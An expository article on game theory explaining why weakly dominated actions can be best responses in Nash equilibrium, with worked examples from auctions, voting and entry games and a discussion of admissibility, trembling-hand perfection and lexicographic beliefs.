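# Why weakly dominated actions can be best responses in equilibrium, and when this defeats a mechanism

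## Games, mechanisms and weak dominance

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which people's results depend partly on what others do. One choice weakly dominates another if it never turns out worse, whatever the others do, and turns out better in at least one case. In mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for auctions, school admissions and votes, designers often assume that nobody will pick a weakly dominated option. Standard equilibrium reasoning does not guarantee this, because such an option can be as good a reply as any to what everyone else is doing. When people pick such options, some well-known mechanisms produce results that their designers did not want.

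### Games and equilibrium

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that is higher for outcomes the player likes better. In the games below, the players choose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices.

Two flatmates, Ana and Ben, will come home together tonight. Each decides in the morning whether to carry a key. One key gets both of them in. Each has a payoff of 1 if they get in and 0 if they are locked out, and carrying a key does not itself lower the payoff. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

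| | Ben carries a key | Ben leaves his key |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana carries a key** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Ana leaves her key** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers come from a game in Apt's lecture notes *Strategic games* (2015). The keys only make the game easier to picture.

A player's strategy is either a single action or a lottery over several. Players judge a lottery by its expected payoff, the average weighted by probability. A best response is an action that maximises a player's expected payoff given what the player expects the others to do. If Ana expects Ben to leave his key, her only best response is to carry hers. If she expects him to carry his, both of her actions are best responses, since she gets 1 either way.

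A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The key game has three equilibria in which neither player randomizes: both carry a key, only Ana does, and only Ben does. Both leaving their keys is not an equilibrium, because either player would do better by carrying one.

### Strict dominance, weak dominance and dominant actions

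Write u(a, x) for the payoff a player gets from action a when the other players' actions are x. For two actions a and b of the same player:

- a **strictly dominates** b if u(a, x) > u(b, x) for every x.
- a **weakly dominates** b if u(a, x) ≥ u(b, x) for every x, and u(a, x) > u(b, x) for at least one x.
- a is **dominant** if u(a, x) ≥ u(b, x) for every x and for every other action b.

An action is strictly dominated if some alternative strictly dominates it, and weakly dominated if some alternative weakly dominates it. Every strictly dominated action is therefore also weakly dominated. Most of the interesting problems come from actions that are weakly but not strictly dominated.

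For Ana, carrying a key weakly dominates leaving it. If Ben carries his, she gets 1 either way. If he does not, she gets 1 by carrying hers and 0 by leaving it. The dominance is not strict because her two actions give the same payoff when Ben has a key.

The word "dominant" covers situations that differ a lot in how firmly they determine behaviour. Small changes to the key story produce each of them. The table gives Ana's payoffs, first when Ben carries his key and then when he leaves it.

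| Variant | Ana carries | Ana leaves it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her key also opens her mailbox, which is worth 1 more to her | 2, 2 | 1, 0 | Carrying is strictly dominant |
| The original game | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | Carrying is the unique dominant action, but not strictly dominant |
| The front door is never locked | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Both actions are dominant |

With the mailbox, Ana loses by leaving her key no matter what Ben does. In the original game she loses in only one of the two cases, so her reason to carry the key is only as strong as her belief that this case might arise. The original game is an example of unique weak dominance, meaning that a player has exactly one dominant action and every other action is weakly dominated. With the unlocked door, neither action is weakly dominated, so dominance gives her no guidance and she may choose either.

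Two dominant actions of the same player always tie like this. If a and b are both dominant, then u(a, x) ≥ u(b, x) and u(b, x) ≥ u(a, x) for every x, so the two payoffs are always equal. The other players and the designer may still care which one the player chooses. In the experiment in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026), two workers each report being a beginner or an expert, and the reports determine their pay and tasks. A beginner gets the same payoff from either report, whatever the co-worker reports. An expert always gets more by reporting truthfully. So under the same rules, telling the truth is strictly dominant for an expert but only one of two dominant actions for a beginner.

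Papers define these terms differently. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, define "weakly dominates" by the inequality ≥ alone, with no strict gain required. On that definition, two payoff-equivalent actions weakly dominate each other, and every action weakly dominates itself. Apt requires a strict gain somewhere and reserves "weakly dominant" for an action that weakly dominates all the others, so a player can have at most one. A reader comparing the two could easily mistake this difference in terminology for a disagreement about a theorem. The definitions listed above apply throughout, so a weakly dominated action is strictly worse in at least one case than the action that dominates it, and a player may have several dominant actions.

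### Types, mechanisms and what a designer wants

Most of game theory takes the rules of a game as given and works out how people will play it. In mechanism design, the theorist starts from a desired outcome and asks whether some institution could bring it about. Maskin (2007), in a Nobel Prize lecture, described this as the "engineering" side of economic theory.

This is hard because the participants know things the designer does not. A participant's type is their private preferences or characteristics, such as the value a bidder places on a painting. In the settings treated here, a participant's payoff depends only on the outcome and their own type. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible combinations of types. The usual model assumes that everyone shares the same prior, and that each participant uses it, together with their own type, to judge how likely the others' types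 are. An interior prior gives every combination of types positive probability, so nobody can rule out any combination of the others' types. Under complete information, the prior puts probability one on a single combination, and everybody knows everybody's type. With types, a strategy assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each type a player might have. In equilibrium, every type that can occur plays a best response on average, given its beliefs about the others.

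A mechanism consists of the messages that participants may send and a rule that assigns an outcome to each combination of messages. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the object and who pays what. Together with participants' types and a prior over those types, a mechanism defines a game in which the actions are messages. In a direct mechanism, each participant's message is a report of their own type, and the report may be false.

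A social choice function is a rule f that names the outcome the designer wants for each combination of types. Let w(z, t) be the payoff that a participant of type t gets from outcome z. Then f is strategy-proof if, for every participant,

w(f(t, s), t) ≥ w(f(r, s), t)

for every true type t, every alternative report r and every combination s of the others' reports. In words, if the designer collects reports and applies f to them, then reporting one's true type is a dominant action. The prior appears nowhere in the condition, which is a large part of its appeal: a participant needs no opinion about the others to see that the truth is safe. But the inequality is ≥. Strategy-proofness allows a lie to do exactly as well as the truth, in some cases or in all of them.

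Whether that matters depends on how much the designer requires. A mechanism partially implements f if at least one of its equilibria produces the outcome that f prescribes. It fully implements f if an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium produces that outcome. An equilibrium with any other outcome is a bad equilibrium. Maskin and Sjöström, in a handbook chapter on implementation theory, use the stricter standard and require the set of equilibrium outcomes to coincide with the set of desired outcomes in every possible state. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) justifies full implementation by its robustness, since it does no harm if the players settle on the equilibrium the designer likes least. Some papers, including *Market tallies* (2026), write "weakly implements" for partial implementation, a usage unrelated to weak dominance.

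The revelation principle, the best-known theorem of mechanism design, concerns only partial implementation. It says that a direct mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism in an equilibrium where everyone reports truthfully. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, points out that this does not rule out other equilibria of the direct mechanism. Whitmeyer also proves a converse. Under mild conditions on how a designer evaluates a set of equilibria, a designer who can switch to a truthful direct mechanism without loss in every environment must be judging each mechanism by its most favourable equilibrium.

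Whether a mechanism achieves full implementation also depends on the kind of equilibrium considered, so Velez and Brown include the solution concept in their definition. The same mechanism can succeed when the designer counts only equilibria in which everyone uses a dominant action but fail when all Nash equilibria count, because the larger set can include more combinations of actions.

### The second-price auction

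The second-price auction, which William Vickrey proposed in 1961, is the standard example of a strategy-proof mechanism. A seller offers one object, and each bidder submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder gets the object and pays the highest of the other bids, and everyone else pays nothing. If several bidders tie for the highest bid, a fair lottery picks the winner, as in Krishna's *Auction Theory, 2nd Edition* (2009). A winner with value v who pays p has a payoff of v − p, and a loser has a payoff of 0.

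To show that bidding one's value is a dominant action, take a bidder with value v and let h be the highest rival bid. The bidder cannot influence h, which is the price if they win. So winning yields v − h, losing yields 0, and a tie among k bidders yields (v − h)/k on average, which lies between the two. The bid affects only which of these results occurs.

- If h < v, winning is the best result available. A bid of v wins.
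- If h > v, winning means a loss, so losing is the best result available. A bid of v loses.
- If h = v, winning and losing both yield 0, and every bid is equally good.

A bid of v therefore does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. With v = 100 and h = 80, for example, every bid above 80 earns 20, and every bid below 80 earns nothing.

Bidding v is also the only dominant strategy. A bidder who bids b below v misses a profitable purchase if h falls between b and v, and one who bids b above v buys at a loss if h falls between v and b. Every other bid therefore does worse than v against some rival bid and never does better, so v weakly dominates it. As in the original key game, the dominance is unique but not strict, since a bid of 95 does just as well as a bid of 100 against h = 80.

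Whether the dominant bid is unique can depend on the tie-breaking rule. Suppose that bids must be whole numbers and that the rival wins all ties. For a bidder with value 7, bidding 8 instead of 7 changes the outcome only when the rival bids 7. The bidder then wins at a price of 7 and gains zero, so 7 and 8 are both dominant. If a fair lottery breaks ties instead, 8 is not dominant, because a bidder who bids 8 against a rival bid of 8 sometimes wins at a price of 8, for a loss of 1.

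The proof also assumes that bidders care only about their own net gain. A bidder who enjoys seeing a rival pay more has a reason to bid above v when they expect to lose.

Whether bidding one's value is a dominant action depends on the price rule. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so someone who bids their value earns 0 whether they win or lose, and would do better by bidding less whenever the rivals' bids are low. Apt proves that, among sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins and only the winner pays, only the second-price rule makes bidding one's value a dominant action.

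### Dominated actions in equilibrium

A strictly dominated action is never played in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a strictly dominates b, and the other players play x in equilibrium. Then u(a, x) > u(b, x), so b is not a best response. The same holds if the others randomise, because a gives a higher payoff than b whatever they end up playing, and so a higher expected payoff.

The argument needs the strict inequality to hold at x, the combination that the others actually play. Weak dominance guarantees a strict inequality for at least one combination, but that combination may not be x. In the key game, Ana carrying her key and Ben leaving his is a Nash equilibrium, even though carrying weakly dominates leaving for Ben. When Ana carries her key, Ben gets 1 whether or not he carries his.

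Designers cannot ignore such cases, because strict dominance is hard to arrange. According to game theory notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, only a few interesting strategic situations give players a strictly dominant action, while weak dominance is more common, notably in suitably designed auctions. One of these, the second-price auction, also has Nash equilibria in which bidders submit weakly dominated bids.

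## Why a weakly dominated action can be a best response in equilibrium

In the key game, Ben loses nothing by leaving his key at home, because Ana is certain to carry hers. A weakly dominated action can be a best response only if, as here, the other players are certain to avoid the actions that would make it do worse than the action that dominates it.

### The zero-probability condition

Let q be a player's belief about the others. It assigns a probability q(x) to each combination x of their actions. The expected payoff from an action a is then

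U(a, q) = Σ q(x) u(a, x), summed over every x.

Suppose that a weakly dominates b. Let D be the set of cases in which a is strictly better, so that u(a, x) > u(b, x) for every x in D. In all other cases the two actions give equal payoffs, and those terms cancel when one expected payoff is subtracted from the other:

U(a, q) − U(b, q) = Σ q(x) [u(a, x) − u(b, x)], summed over x in D only.

Every bracket in this sum is positive, and no probability is negative. The sum is therefore zero if q gives probability zero to every case in D, and positive otherwise. If it is positive, a does better than b, so b is a best response to q only if q(x) = 0 for every x in D.

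If a is a dominant action, the condition is also sufficient. A dominant action is a best response to every belief, so an action that ties with it is a best response too. If a is not dominant, some third action might give a higher payoff than both.

The action b can be a best response only if the player gives D a probability of exactly zero. A player who is 99.9 per cent sure that no case in D will arise still expects to do slightly worse with b than with a.

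Under strict dominance, D contains every possible case, so no belief can give D probability zero. When two actions are both dominant, D is empty and they tie under every belief, as they did for the beginners in Brown and colleagues' experiment.

In equilibrium a player's beliefs match what the others actually do, so a weakly dominated action can be a best response only if the others never play the combinations of actions against which it does worse. When players have private types, the prior also matters, because a combination of messages has probability zero if none of the type combinations the player considers possible would lead the others to send it. In a direct mechanism with an interior prior, truthful rivals send every combination of reports with positive probability, so a weakly dominated lie is never a best response. Rivals who do not report truthfully may leave some combinations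 out, and then such a lie can be a best response even with an interior prior.

### The converse: full-support beliefs

A full-support belief gives positive probability to every combination of the others' actions. By the formula above, a weakly dominated action is never a best response to such a belief. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved that, conversely, every action in a finite two-player game that is not weakly dominated is a best response to some full-support belief. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, start from this equivalence. They interpret a player who avoids weakly dominated actions as one who rules out nothing the others might do.

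The theorem needs a slightly wider notion of dominance, in which the dominating alternative may be a lottery over actions. A game from *Weak Dominance and Never Best Responses*, a chapter of lecture notes, shows why. These are the payoffs of the player who chooses the row:

| | Rival plays X | Rival plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Neither A nor B dominates C. A fair lottery between A and B earns 1 on average in each column, the same as C. So C is undominated, and it is a best response to the belief that X and Y are equally likely, under which all three actions earn 1 on average. If C earned 0.9 in both columns instead, still no single action would dominate it, but the lottery would. C would then not be a best response to any belief, because under any belief the better of A and B earns at least 1.

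The converse has a short proof by linear programming. It starts with an undominated action b and all the lotteries m that do at least as well as b in every case.

1. Find the lottery among them with the largest total gain over b, adding up u(m, x) − u(b, x) over all cases. This largest gain must be zero. A positive total would mean a strict gain somewhere, and m would then dominate b.
2. By the duality theorem of linear programming, each requirement "m does at least as well as b in case x" has a price λ(x) ≥ 0, such that the sum of (1 + λ(x)) [u(m, x) − u(b, x)] over all cases is at most zero for every lottery m, including those that break the requirements.
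3. The weights 1 + λ(x) are all positive. Dividing them by their total turns them into a full-support belief, and under that belief no lottery does better than b.

The proof works the same way whether x is one rival's action or a combination of several rivals' actions. The theorem therefore extends to three or more players, as long as players may believe that their rivals' actions are correlated. Kline, Huang and Man (2025) state this general version in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* and credit it to Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook.

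If beliefs must treat the rivals as independent, an undominated action may not be a best response to any full-support belief. Suppose two people each choose red or blue, and a third player can bet on their choices. A bet on "both red" or "both blue" pays 8 if it is right, a bet on "they match" pays 4 if it is right, and declining to bet pays 3 for certain. If the third player assigns probability 45 per cent to both red, 45 per cent to both blue and 5 per cent to each mixed pair, all three bets have an expected payoff of 3.6. The matching bet is then a best response to a full-support belief, so it is undominated.

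If the two people act independently, the matching bet is never a best response. It is always worth the average of the other two bets, so it can be a best response only if those two are worth the same. Under independence, that requires the two people's probabilities of red to add up to one. The chance of a match is then at most one half, and the matching bet is worth at most 2, less than the 3 from declining. Players randomise independently in a Nash equilibrium, so nobody would choose the matching bet, although nothing dominates it. The theorem's claim that dominated actions are never best responses to full-support beliefs holds for any number of players, whether or not their actions are correlated.

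*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) proves that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, possibly with lotteries, in which nobody uses a weakly dominated action. In one of its examples, this equilibrium requires lotteries. Two players each show heads, tails or the edge of a coin. If either shows the edge, both lose 1. Otherwise, one player wins 1 from the other if the faces match, and the other wins 1 if they differ. Without lotteries, the only equilibrium is for both to show the edge, which is weakly dominated for each of them. Showing the edge is still a best response there, because once one player does it, the other loses 1 whatever they do. With lotteries, there is also an equilibrium in which each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

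### An auction that the wrong bidder wins

Carla and Dan bid in a second-price auction. The object is worth 10 to Carla and 6 to Dan, and both know this. If each bids their value, Carla wins and pays 6. If instead Carla bids 0 and Dan bids 12, Dan wins and pays nothing.

| | Carla (value 10) | Dan (value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | 0 | 12 |
| Payoff | 0 | 6 |
| Payoff if both bid their values | 4 | 0 |
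| Rival bids against which truth is strictly better | from 0 to just under 10 | from just over 6 to 12 |

Both bids are weakly dominated by bidding truthfully, and both are best responses. To win, Carla would have to pay 12 for something worth 10 to her, so she can't do better than lose, which a bid of 0 does. Dan gets the object for nothing, and no bid could improve on that. The last row of the table gives the set D for each bidder. Each bid is a best response only because of the other, since Dan's 12 lies outside Carla's set and Carla's 0 lies outside Dan's.

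Any pair of bids in which Dan offers at least 10 and Carla at most 6 is an equilibrium for the same reasons. A similar equilibrium exists even when the bidders don't know each other's values. Suppose that no value can exceed 12, and that Dan bids 12 and Carla bids 0 whatever their values are. Carla can then win only at a price of 12, so she can never gain by winning, and Dan always wins for free. These bids are an equilibrium under every prior, including every interior one.

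Here the object goes to the person who values it less, and the seller collects 0 instead of 6. Other equilibria harm only the seller. If Carla bids 10 and Dan bids 0, Carla, who values the object more, wins and pays nothing. Dan's bid is weakly dominated, but he could win only by bidding at least 10, so every losing bid is equally good for him. Velez and Brown analyse an equilibrium like this, in which the losing bidders choose at random among bids that are sure to lose.

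### Three voters who elect the candidate nobody wants

Three people choose between candidates A and B by majority vote. Each gets a payoff of 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins.

A single vote matters only when the other two voters split, because if they agree, they decide the result. When they split, a vote for A elects A and a vote for B elects B. Voting for B is therefore weakly dominated, and D contains only the cases in which the others split.

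Suppose that all three vote for B. Each voter faces two votes for B from the others, so switching to A would not change the result. Voting for B is therefore a best response for each of them, and they unanimously elect the candidate they all like less. Two voters could elect A by switching together, but Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by switching alone.

In the equilibrium where all three vote for A, each voter would also do equally well by voting for B, because the other two agree. The best-response test does not favour this good equilibrium over the bad one, because in both a vote counts only if the other two voters disagree, which has probability zero.

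Assuming that players know one another to be rational does not remove the bad equilibrium. A strategy is rationalizable, roughly, if it is a best response to a belief about rivals who are themselves playing best responses to such beliefs, and so on without end. Asheim and Dufwenberg point out that such a strategy can still be weakly dominated. A vote for B is an example, because each voter can expect two votes for B from people who expect the same.

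### A threat that nobody carries out

A firm has a market to itself, and a second firm is deciding whether to enter. If it enters, the incumbent can fight a price war or share the market. The entrant moves first, so the incumbent's strategy is a plan for what to do if the second firm enters. The entrant's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Incumbent plans to fight | Incumbent plans to share |
|---|---|---|
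| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Entrant enters** | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Planning to share weakly dominates planning to fight, and D contains only one case, entry. In one equilibrium, the entrant comes in and the incumbent shares. In another, the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out, because it would lose 1 by entering. Since the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets the same payoff whether it plans to fight or to share, so planning to fight is a best response.

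In all three examples the harmful cases are off path, but the examples differ in whether the player with the dominated action gets to act. In the auction, Dan never bids below 10, but Carla still submits her bid of 0, and anyone who knew her value could see that it was dominated. The same is true of the voters. In the entry game, the entrant stays out, so the incumbent never has to choose between fighting and sharing, and an outside observer sees no dominated behaviour.

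An incumbent who is surprised by entry can reconsider its threat to fight. Fighting then yields 0 and sharing yields 1, so the incumbent would not want to carry out the threat. Subgame perfection, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium, rules out the threat because it requires each plan to remain optimal from every point at which a fresh game would begin, whether or not play gets there. It does not rule out the weakly dominated actions in the auction or the vote, where everyone moves at once and nobody can revise a choice after seeing what the others did.

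The threat raises the incumbent's payoff from 1 to 2, and Dan gains from his bid of 12. Neither could do better with an undominated action given what the others do, but the others act as they do partly because of the dominated action. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Empirical equilibrium*, build a bargaining game around this effect. Two partners, Underdog and Top Dog, bid 10, 15 or 20 for a pie of 40 units. The higher bidder takes the pie and pays the bid to the other, and Top Dog wins ties. The pie shrinks to 20 units if Underdog takes it.

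For Underdog, a bid of 10 weakly dominates a bid of 15. Underdog's payoff differs between the two only if Top Dog bids 10, in which case bidding 15 leaves Underdog with 5 instead of 10. In the only equilibrium without dominated bids, both partners bid 10 and Underdog receives 10. But suppose Underdog bids 15 with probability p and 10 otherwise. Top Dog then expects 30 − 15p from bidding 10 and gets 25 for certain from bidding 15, so 15 is a best response if p is at least one third. When Top Dog bids 15, Underdog receives 15 from either bid, so the dominated bid is also a best response. The chance that Underdog bids 15 deters Top Dog from bidding 10, the only case in which the dominated bid would leave Underdog worse off.

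### Why designed games have so many ties

An action can be weakly dominated without being strictly dominated only if some payoffs tie, and exact ties are a coincidence when payoffs are arbitrary. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) proves that for generic payoffs, meaning all but a negligible set of possible payoffs, every weakly dominated action is also strictly dominated. By this reasoning, a weakly dominated action should almost never be a best response in equilibrium.

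Weakly dominated actions can be best responses in institutions because the rules produce ties. A mechanism maps many combinations of messages to far fewer outcomes. When Dan bids 12, Carla gets nothing and pays nothing whatever she bids below 12. These bids tie whether her value is 9.7 or 10.3, because the tie comes from the outcome rule. Brandenburger and colleagues list auctions and voting among the games of interest that are not generic. Velez and Brown add that neither long-standing institutions nor games chosen by a designer are random draws from the set of all games.

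### What a mistaken belief costs

The difference U(a, q) − U(b, q) is also the player's expected loss from choosing b instead of a. It is the sum of the payoff gaps in the cases in D, each weighted by the probability of that case.

Suppose that Dan bids 12 most of the time but bids his value, 6, with probability e. When he bids 6, Carla would earn 4 by bidding her value, 10, but earns nothing by bidding 0. When he bids 12, she earns nothing with either bid. Bidding 0 instead of 10 therefore costs her 4e on average. Similarly, if Carla bids 0 most of the time but bids 10 with probability e, bidding 12 instead of 6 costs Dan 4e on average, because he wins at a price of 10 and loses 4 when she bids 10.

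For any e above zero, the bid of 0 is no longer a best response, and the equilibrium disappears. Some theorists therefore accept only equilibria that survive when players make occasional mistakes, or "trembles". But at e = 0.01 Carla gives up only 0.04 on an object worth 10 to her, so a private reason for bidding low, such as a favour from Dan, outweighs the loss if it is worth more than 0.04 to her. She also learns little from experience, because she loses out by bidding low only in the one auction in a hundred in which Dan bids 6.

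Voters risk even less. If each of the other two voters chooses A with probability e, independently, they split with probability 2e(1 − e). At e = 0.05, voting for B lowers a voter's expected payoff by 0.095. With eleven voters, a single vote matters only if the other ten divide five to five, and the expected loss falls to about 0.00006. An incumbent who threatens to fight has an expected loss of e if the plan is binding, because entry occurs with probability e and fighting then yields 1 less than sharing. If the plan is not binding, the expected loss is zero, because the incumbent can still decide to share.

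## Whether a rational player should rule out weakly dominated actions

Carla loses very little by bidding 0 if Dan is unlikely to bid 6. But bidding her value, 10, is never worse for her than bidding 0, so many game theorists hold that a rational player in her position would not bid 0. The requirement that players never use weakly dominated actions is called admissibility. Velez and Brown report that nearly all refinements of Nash equilibrium (rules for discarding implausible equilibria) include this requirement.

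### The case for caution

Switching from a weakly dominated action to the one that dominates it works like insurance without a premium, and nobody disputes this.

A player gains nothing by avoiding a weakly dominated action if D, the set of cases in which the dominating action does better, cannot occur. The argument for caution therefore requires a reason to give D positive probability.

One argument for ruling out weakly dominated actions is that a cautious player gives every combination of the others' actions some probability, however small, and a weakly dominated action is never a best response to such a belief. Carla, for example, chooses before she sees Dan's bid, and the auction rules allow him to bid 6, so if she is cautious she gives that bid some probability.

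The other reason is that Dan might bid a different amount by mistake. This possibility is enough for Carla to prefer a bid of 10, even if she is certain that he is rational and intends to bid 12.

### Trembling hands

Reinhard Selten built slips of the hand into a refinement in 1975. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, or perfect for short, if some sequence of strategy combinations approaches it in which, at step k,

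- every player gives every action positive probability, and
- a player gives an action probability greater than 1/k only if it is a best response to what the others do at that step.

The actions that are not best responses are the mistakes, and they become rarer as k grows. A perfect equilibrium needs only one suitable sequence, so it does not have to survive every pattern of mistakes. Every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium.

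Suppose that two neighbouring countries decide at the same time whether to arm. The payoff of the country choosing the row comes first.

| | Neighbour arms | Neighbour disarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Country arms** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Country disarms** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Arming weakly dominates disarming, since it does better if the neighbour arms and equally well if the neighbour disarms. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both countries arm and one in which both disarm.

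Now suppose the neighbour plans to disarm but arms by mistake with probability e. Arming yields e + 2(1 − e) = 2 − e, and disarming yields 2 − 2e, so arming is better by e, however small e is. Each country can therefore disarm with probability at most 1/k at step k, and no such sequence approaches the equilibrium in which both disarm. The equilibrium in which both countries arm survives, because if each disarms by mistake with probability e, arming yields 1 + e and disarming only 2e.

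The same reasoning applies to every game. At each step the other players use all their actions with positive probability, so a weakly dominated action is not a best response, and its probability shrinks to zero. No perfect equilibrium therefore gives a weakly dominated action positive probability.

With two players the converse also holds, provided that no lottery dominates either player's strategy as a whole. By the full-support theorem, each player's strategy is then a best response to some full-support belief. It is also a best response to the rival's equilibrium strategy, and so to any mixture of the two. If each player follows the equilibrium with probability 1 − e and the other player's full-support belief about them with probability e, both equilibrium strategies remain best responses, and these mixtures approach the equilibrium as e shrinks.

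With three players the proof breaks down, because the full-support belief may treat the two rivals' actions as correlated, while trembling hands slip independently. Suppose that two people each have a button that they strictly prefer not to press. A third player can decline to bet, for 0, or take a bet that

- wins 1 if both press,
- loses 1 if exactly one presses, and
- pays nothing if neither does.

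Declining does not dominate betting, because betting is better if both of the other players press. Nobody presses in equilibrium, so betting is a best response, and the equilibrium in which the third player bets contains no dominated action. But if each of the others independently presses by mistake with probability 0.01, exactly one presses with probability 0.0198 and both with probability 0.0001, so the bet loses 0.0197 on average. The bet loses on average whenever such mistakes are independent and sufficiently unlikely, so the equilibrium is not perfect.

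Roger Myerson pointed out in 1978 that perfection has an awkward property: adding a strictly dominated action to a game can make an imperfect equilibrium perfect. Suppose that each country can also strike first, which always yields −4 for the country that does it. These are one country's payoffs:

| | Neighbour arms | Neighbour disarms | Neighbour strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arms** | 1 | 2 | −3 |
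| **Disarms** | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| **Strikes** | −4 | −4 | −4 |

No rational country would strike, but disarming is now better than arming if the neighbour strikes, so arming no longer dominates disarming. If the neighbour means to disarm but arms by mistake with probability e and strikes by mistake with probability e, arming instead of disarming gains an expected e from the first mistake and loses an expected 2e from the second. Disarming is therefore the best response, and the equilibrium in which both countries disarm becomes perfect.

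Myerson's proper equilibrium excludes this pattern of mistakes by requiring worse mistakes to be much rarer than milder ones. If one action yields less than another at step k, its probability can be at most 1/k times the other's. Striking always yields less than arming, so a neighbour who arms with probability e strikes with probability at most e/k. Arming then gains at least e − 2e/k over disarming, which is positive once k exceeds 2, so the equilibrium in which both disarm is not proper. This relies on a strong assumption about errors. People plausibly avoid worse mistakes more carefully, but properness requires the probability of a worse mistake, divided by that of a milder one, to fall to zero.

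### Agreements that enforce themselves

Admissibility can be defended without assuming that players make mistakes. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, ask which equilibria are self-enforcing and list three conditions that seem necessary: backward induction, iterated dominance and invariance. Backward induction is the reasoning that removed the incumbent's threat to fight. Iterated dominance means, roughly, that a solution should survive the removal of dominated actions. Invariance means that equivalent descriptions of a game should have the same solution.

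Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, describe several interpretations of "self-enforcing". In one, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, a game theorist advises every player, and the question is whether the players would follow the advice. Suppose the theorist tells Carla to bid 0 because Dan will bid 12. Even if she believes this, she has no reason to prefer 0 to 10, and the remote chance that Dan bids less is a reason to prefer 10. Hillas and Kohlberg describe admissibility in a similar way, saying that actions to which the players give zero weight still matter for breaking ties. Once Carla bids 10, Dan's bid of 12 loses him 4, so he has a reason to reject his advice too.

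A tie alone cannot rule out an equilibrium, because players who randomize in equilibrium are indifferent among the actions they mix. Carla's tie is special because one of the tied bids is at least as good as the other whatever Dan does.

In the entry game, subgame perfection rules out the incumbent's threat only because the entrant moves first. If both firms had to commit to a plan at the same time, with the same payoffs, subgame perfection would not rule it out. Admissibility has the further advantage of ruling out the threat in both versions. Hillas and Kohlberg defend this kind of consistency by arguing that a player who must decide in advance can weigh everything that would matter later, and that these considerations affect the player's incentives in the same way.

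### Certainty in equilibrium

However, equilibrium beliefs are correct. Carla gives probability zero to a bid of 6, and Dan never bids 6, so her bid of 0 reduces neither her expected payoff nor her actual one. Requiring her to give a bid of 6 positive probability would require her to believe something false about the equilibrium she is in. The same conflict arises whenever some action goes unused in an equilibrium, because a full-support belief then disagrees with what the players do.

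Selten's definition avoids the conflict by letting the probability of mistakes go to zero, but the expected loss from playing a weakly dominated action then goes to zero too. Maximising expected payoff doesn't determine how to choose between tied actions. Admissibility is therefore an additional principle for breaking ties, and a player who breaks them differently has not miscalculated.

This insurance can also leave the players jointly worse off. Whatever its neighbour does, a country loses nothing by arming, but if both arm, each gets 1 instead of 2. Defenders of admissibility can reply that the better equilibrium is too fragile to rely on, since even a one per cent doubt about the neighbour makes arming the better choice. It does, but the gain from arming is then only 0.01, while each country loses 1 if both arm. Whether the countries should disarm depends on how sure each can be of the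 other, which can't be determined from weak dominance alone.

### When everyone knows that everyone is cautious

A more basic objection arises when players reason about one another's caution. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Samuelson's *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge* (1991) shows that in some games, assuming common knowledge of admissibility leads to a contradiction.

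The payoffs in one of Samuelson's examples fit a game between a resident and a burglar. The resident decides whether to lock the door, and the burglar, who cannot see whether it is locked, decides whether to try it. The resident's payoff is listed first.

| | Burglar stays away | Burglar tries the door |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident locks** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Resident leaves it unlocked** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

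Locking weakly dominates leaving the door unlocked, and the two differ only if the burglar tries the door. The burglar does better by staying away from a locked door and by trying an unlocked one. Samuelson's definition gives each player a choice set, containing exactly those actions that nothing weakly dominates, given the actions the player thinks the rival might take. The reasoning then runs in a circle:

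1. If the resident thinks the burglar might try the door, only locking is admissible.
2. A burglar who knows this will certainly stay away.
3. A resident who knows that the burglar will stay away has no reason to prefer locking, so both actions are admissible.
4. A burglar who knows that the door might be unlocked can no longer rule out trying it, which leads back to step 1.

No pair of choice sets breaks the circle. Once the resident is certain that caution has worked, the reason for caution disappears.

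The contradiction depends on the requirement that a choice set contain every admissible action. If the resident could lock the door at step 3, even though leaving it unlocked would be just as good, the circle would stop. Samuelson considers this way out and objects that something other than admissibility would then be excluding the unlocked door. The objection is fair, but it means the example proves only that residents cannot derive the habit of locking their doors from common knowledge of admissibility alone, not that locking them is inconsistent.

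The difficulty remains even when both players have a unique dominant action. Samuelson proves that admissibility can then always be common knowledge, but the players need not end up with their dominant actions. In the key game, if Ana knows that Ben will carry his key, nothing rules out leaving hers, because that would be worse only if Ben left his. In the consistent solutions known to both players, one player certainly carries a key and the other may do either. Admissibility can require both to carry a key only if each thinks that the other might not. A designer therefore cannot justify counting on dominant actions by saying that "everyone knows that nobody plays dominated ones", because that knowledge can remove a player's reason to avoid a dominated action.

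### Beliefs with a second hypothesis

Brandenburger and colleagues answer Samuelson by redefining belief. A lexicographic belief is an ordered list of probability distributions. The player compares actions by their expected payoff under the first distribution, the primary hypothesis. The player looks at the next distribution only if these payoffs tie, and so on down the list. The player treats anything that appears only in a later distribution as infinitely less likely than what appears in an earlier one, but does not rule it out.

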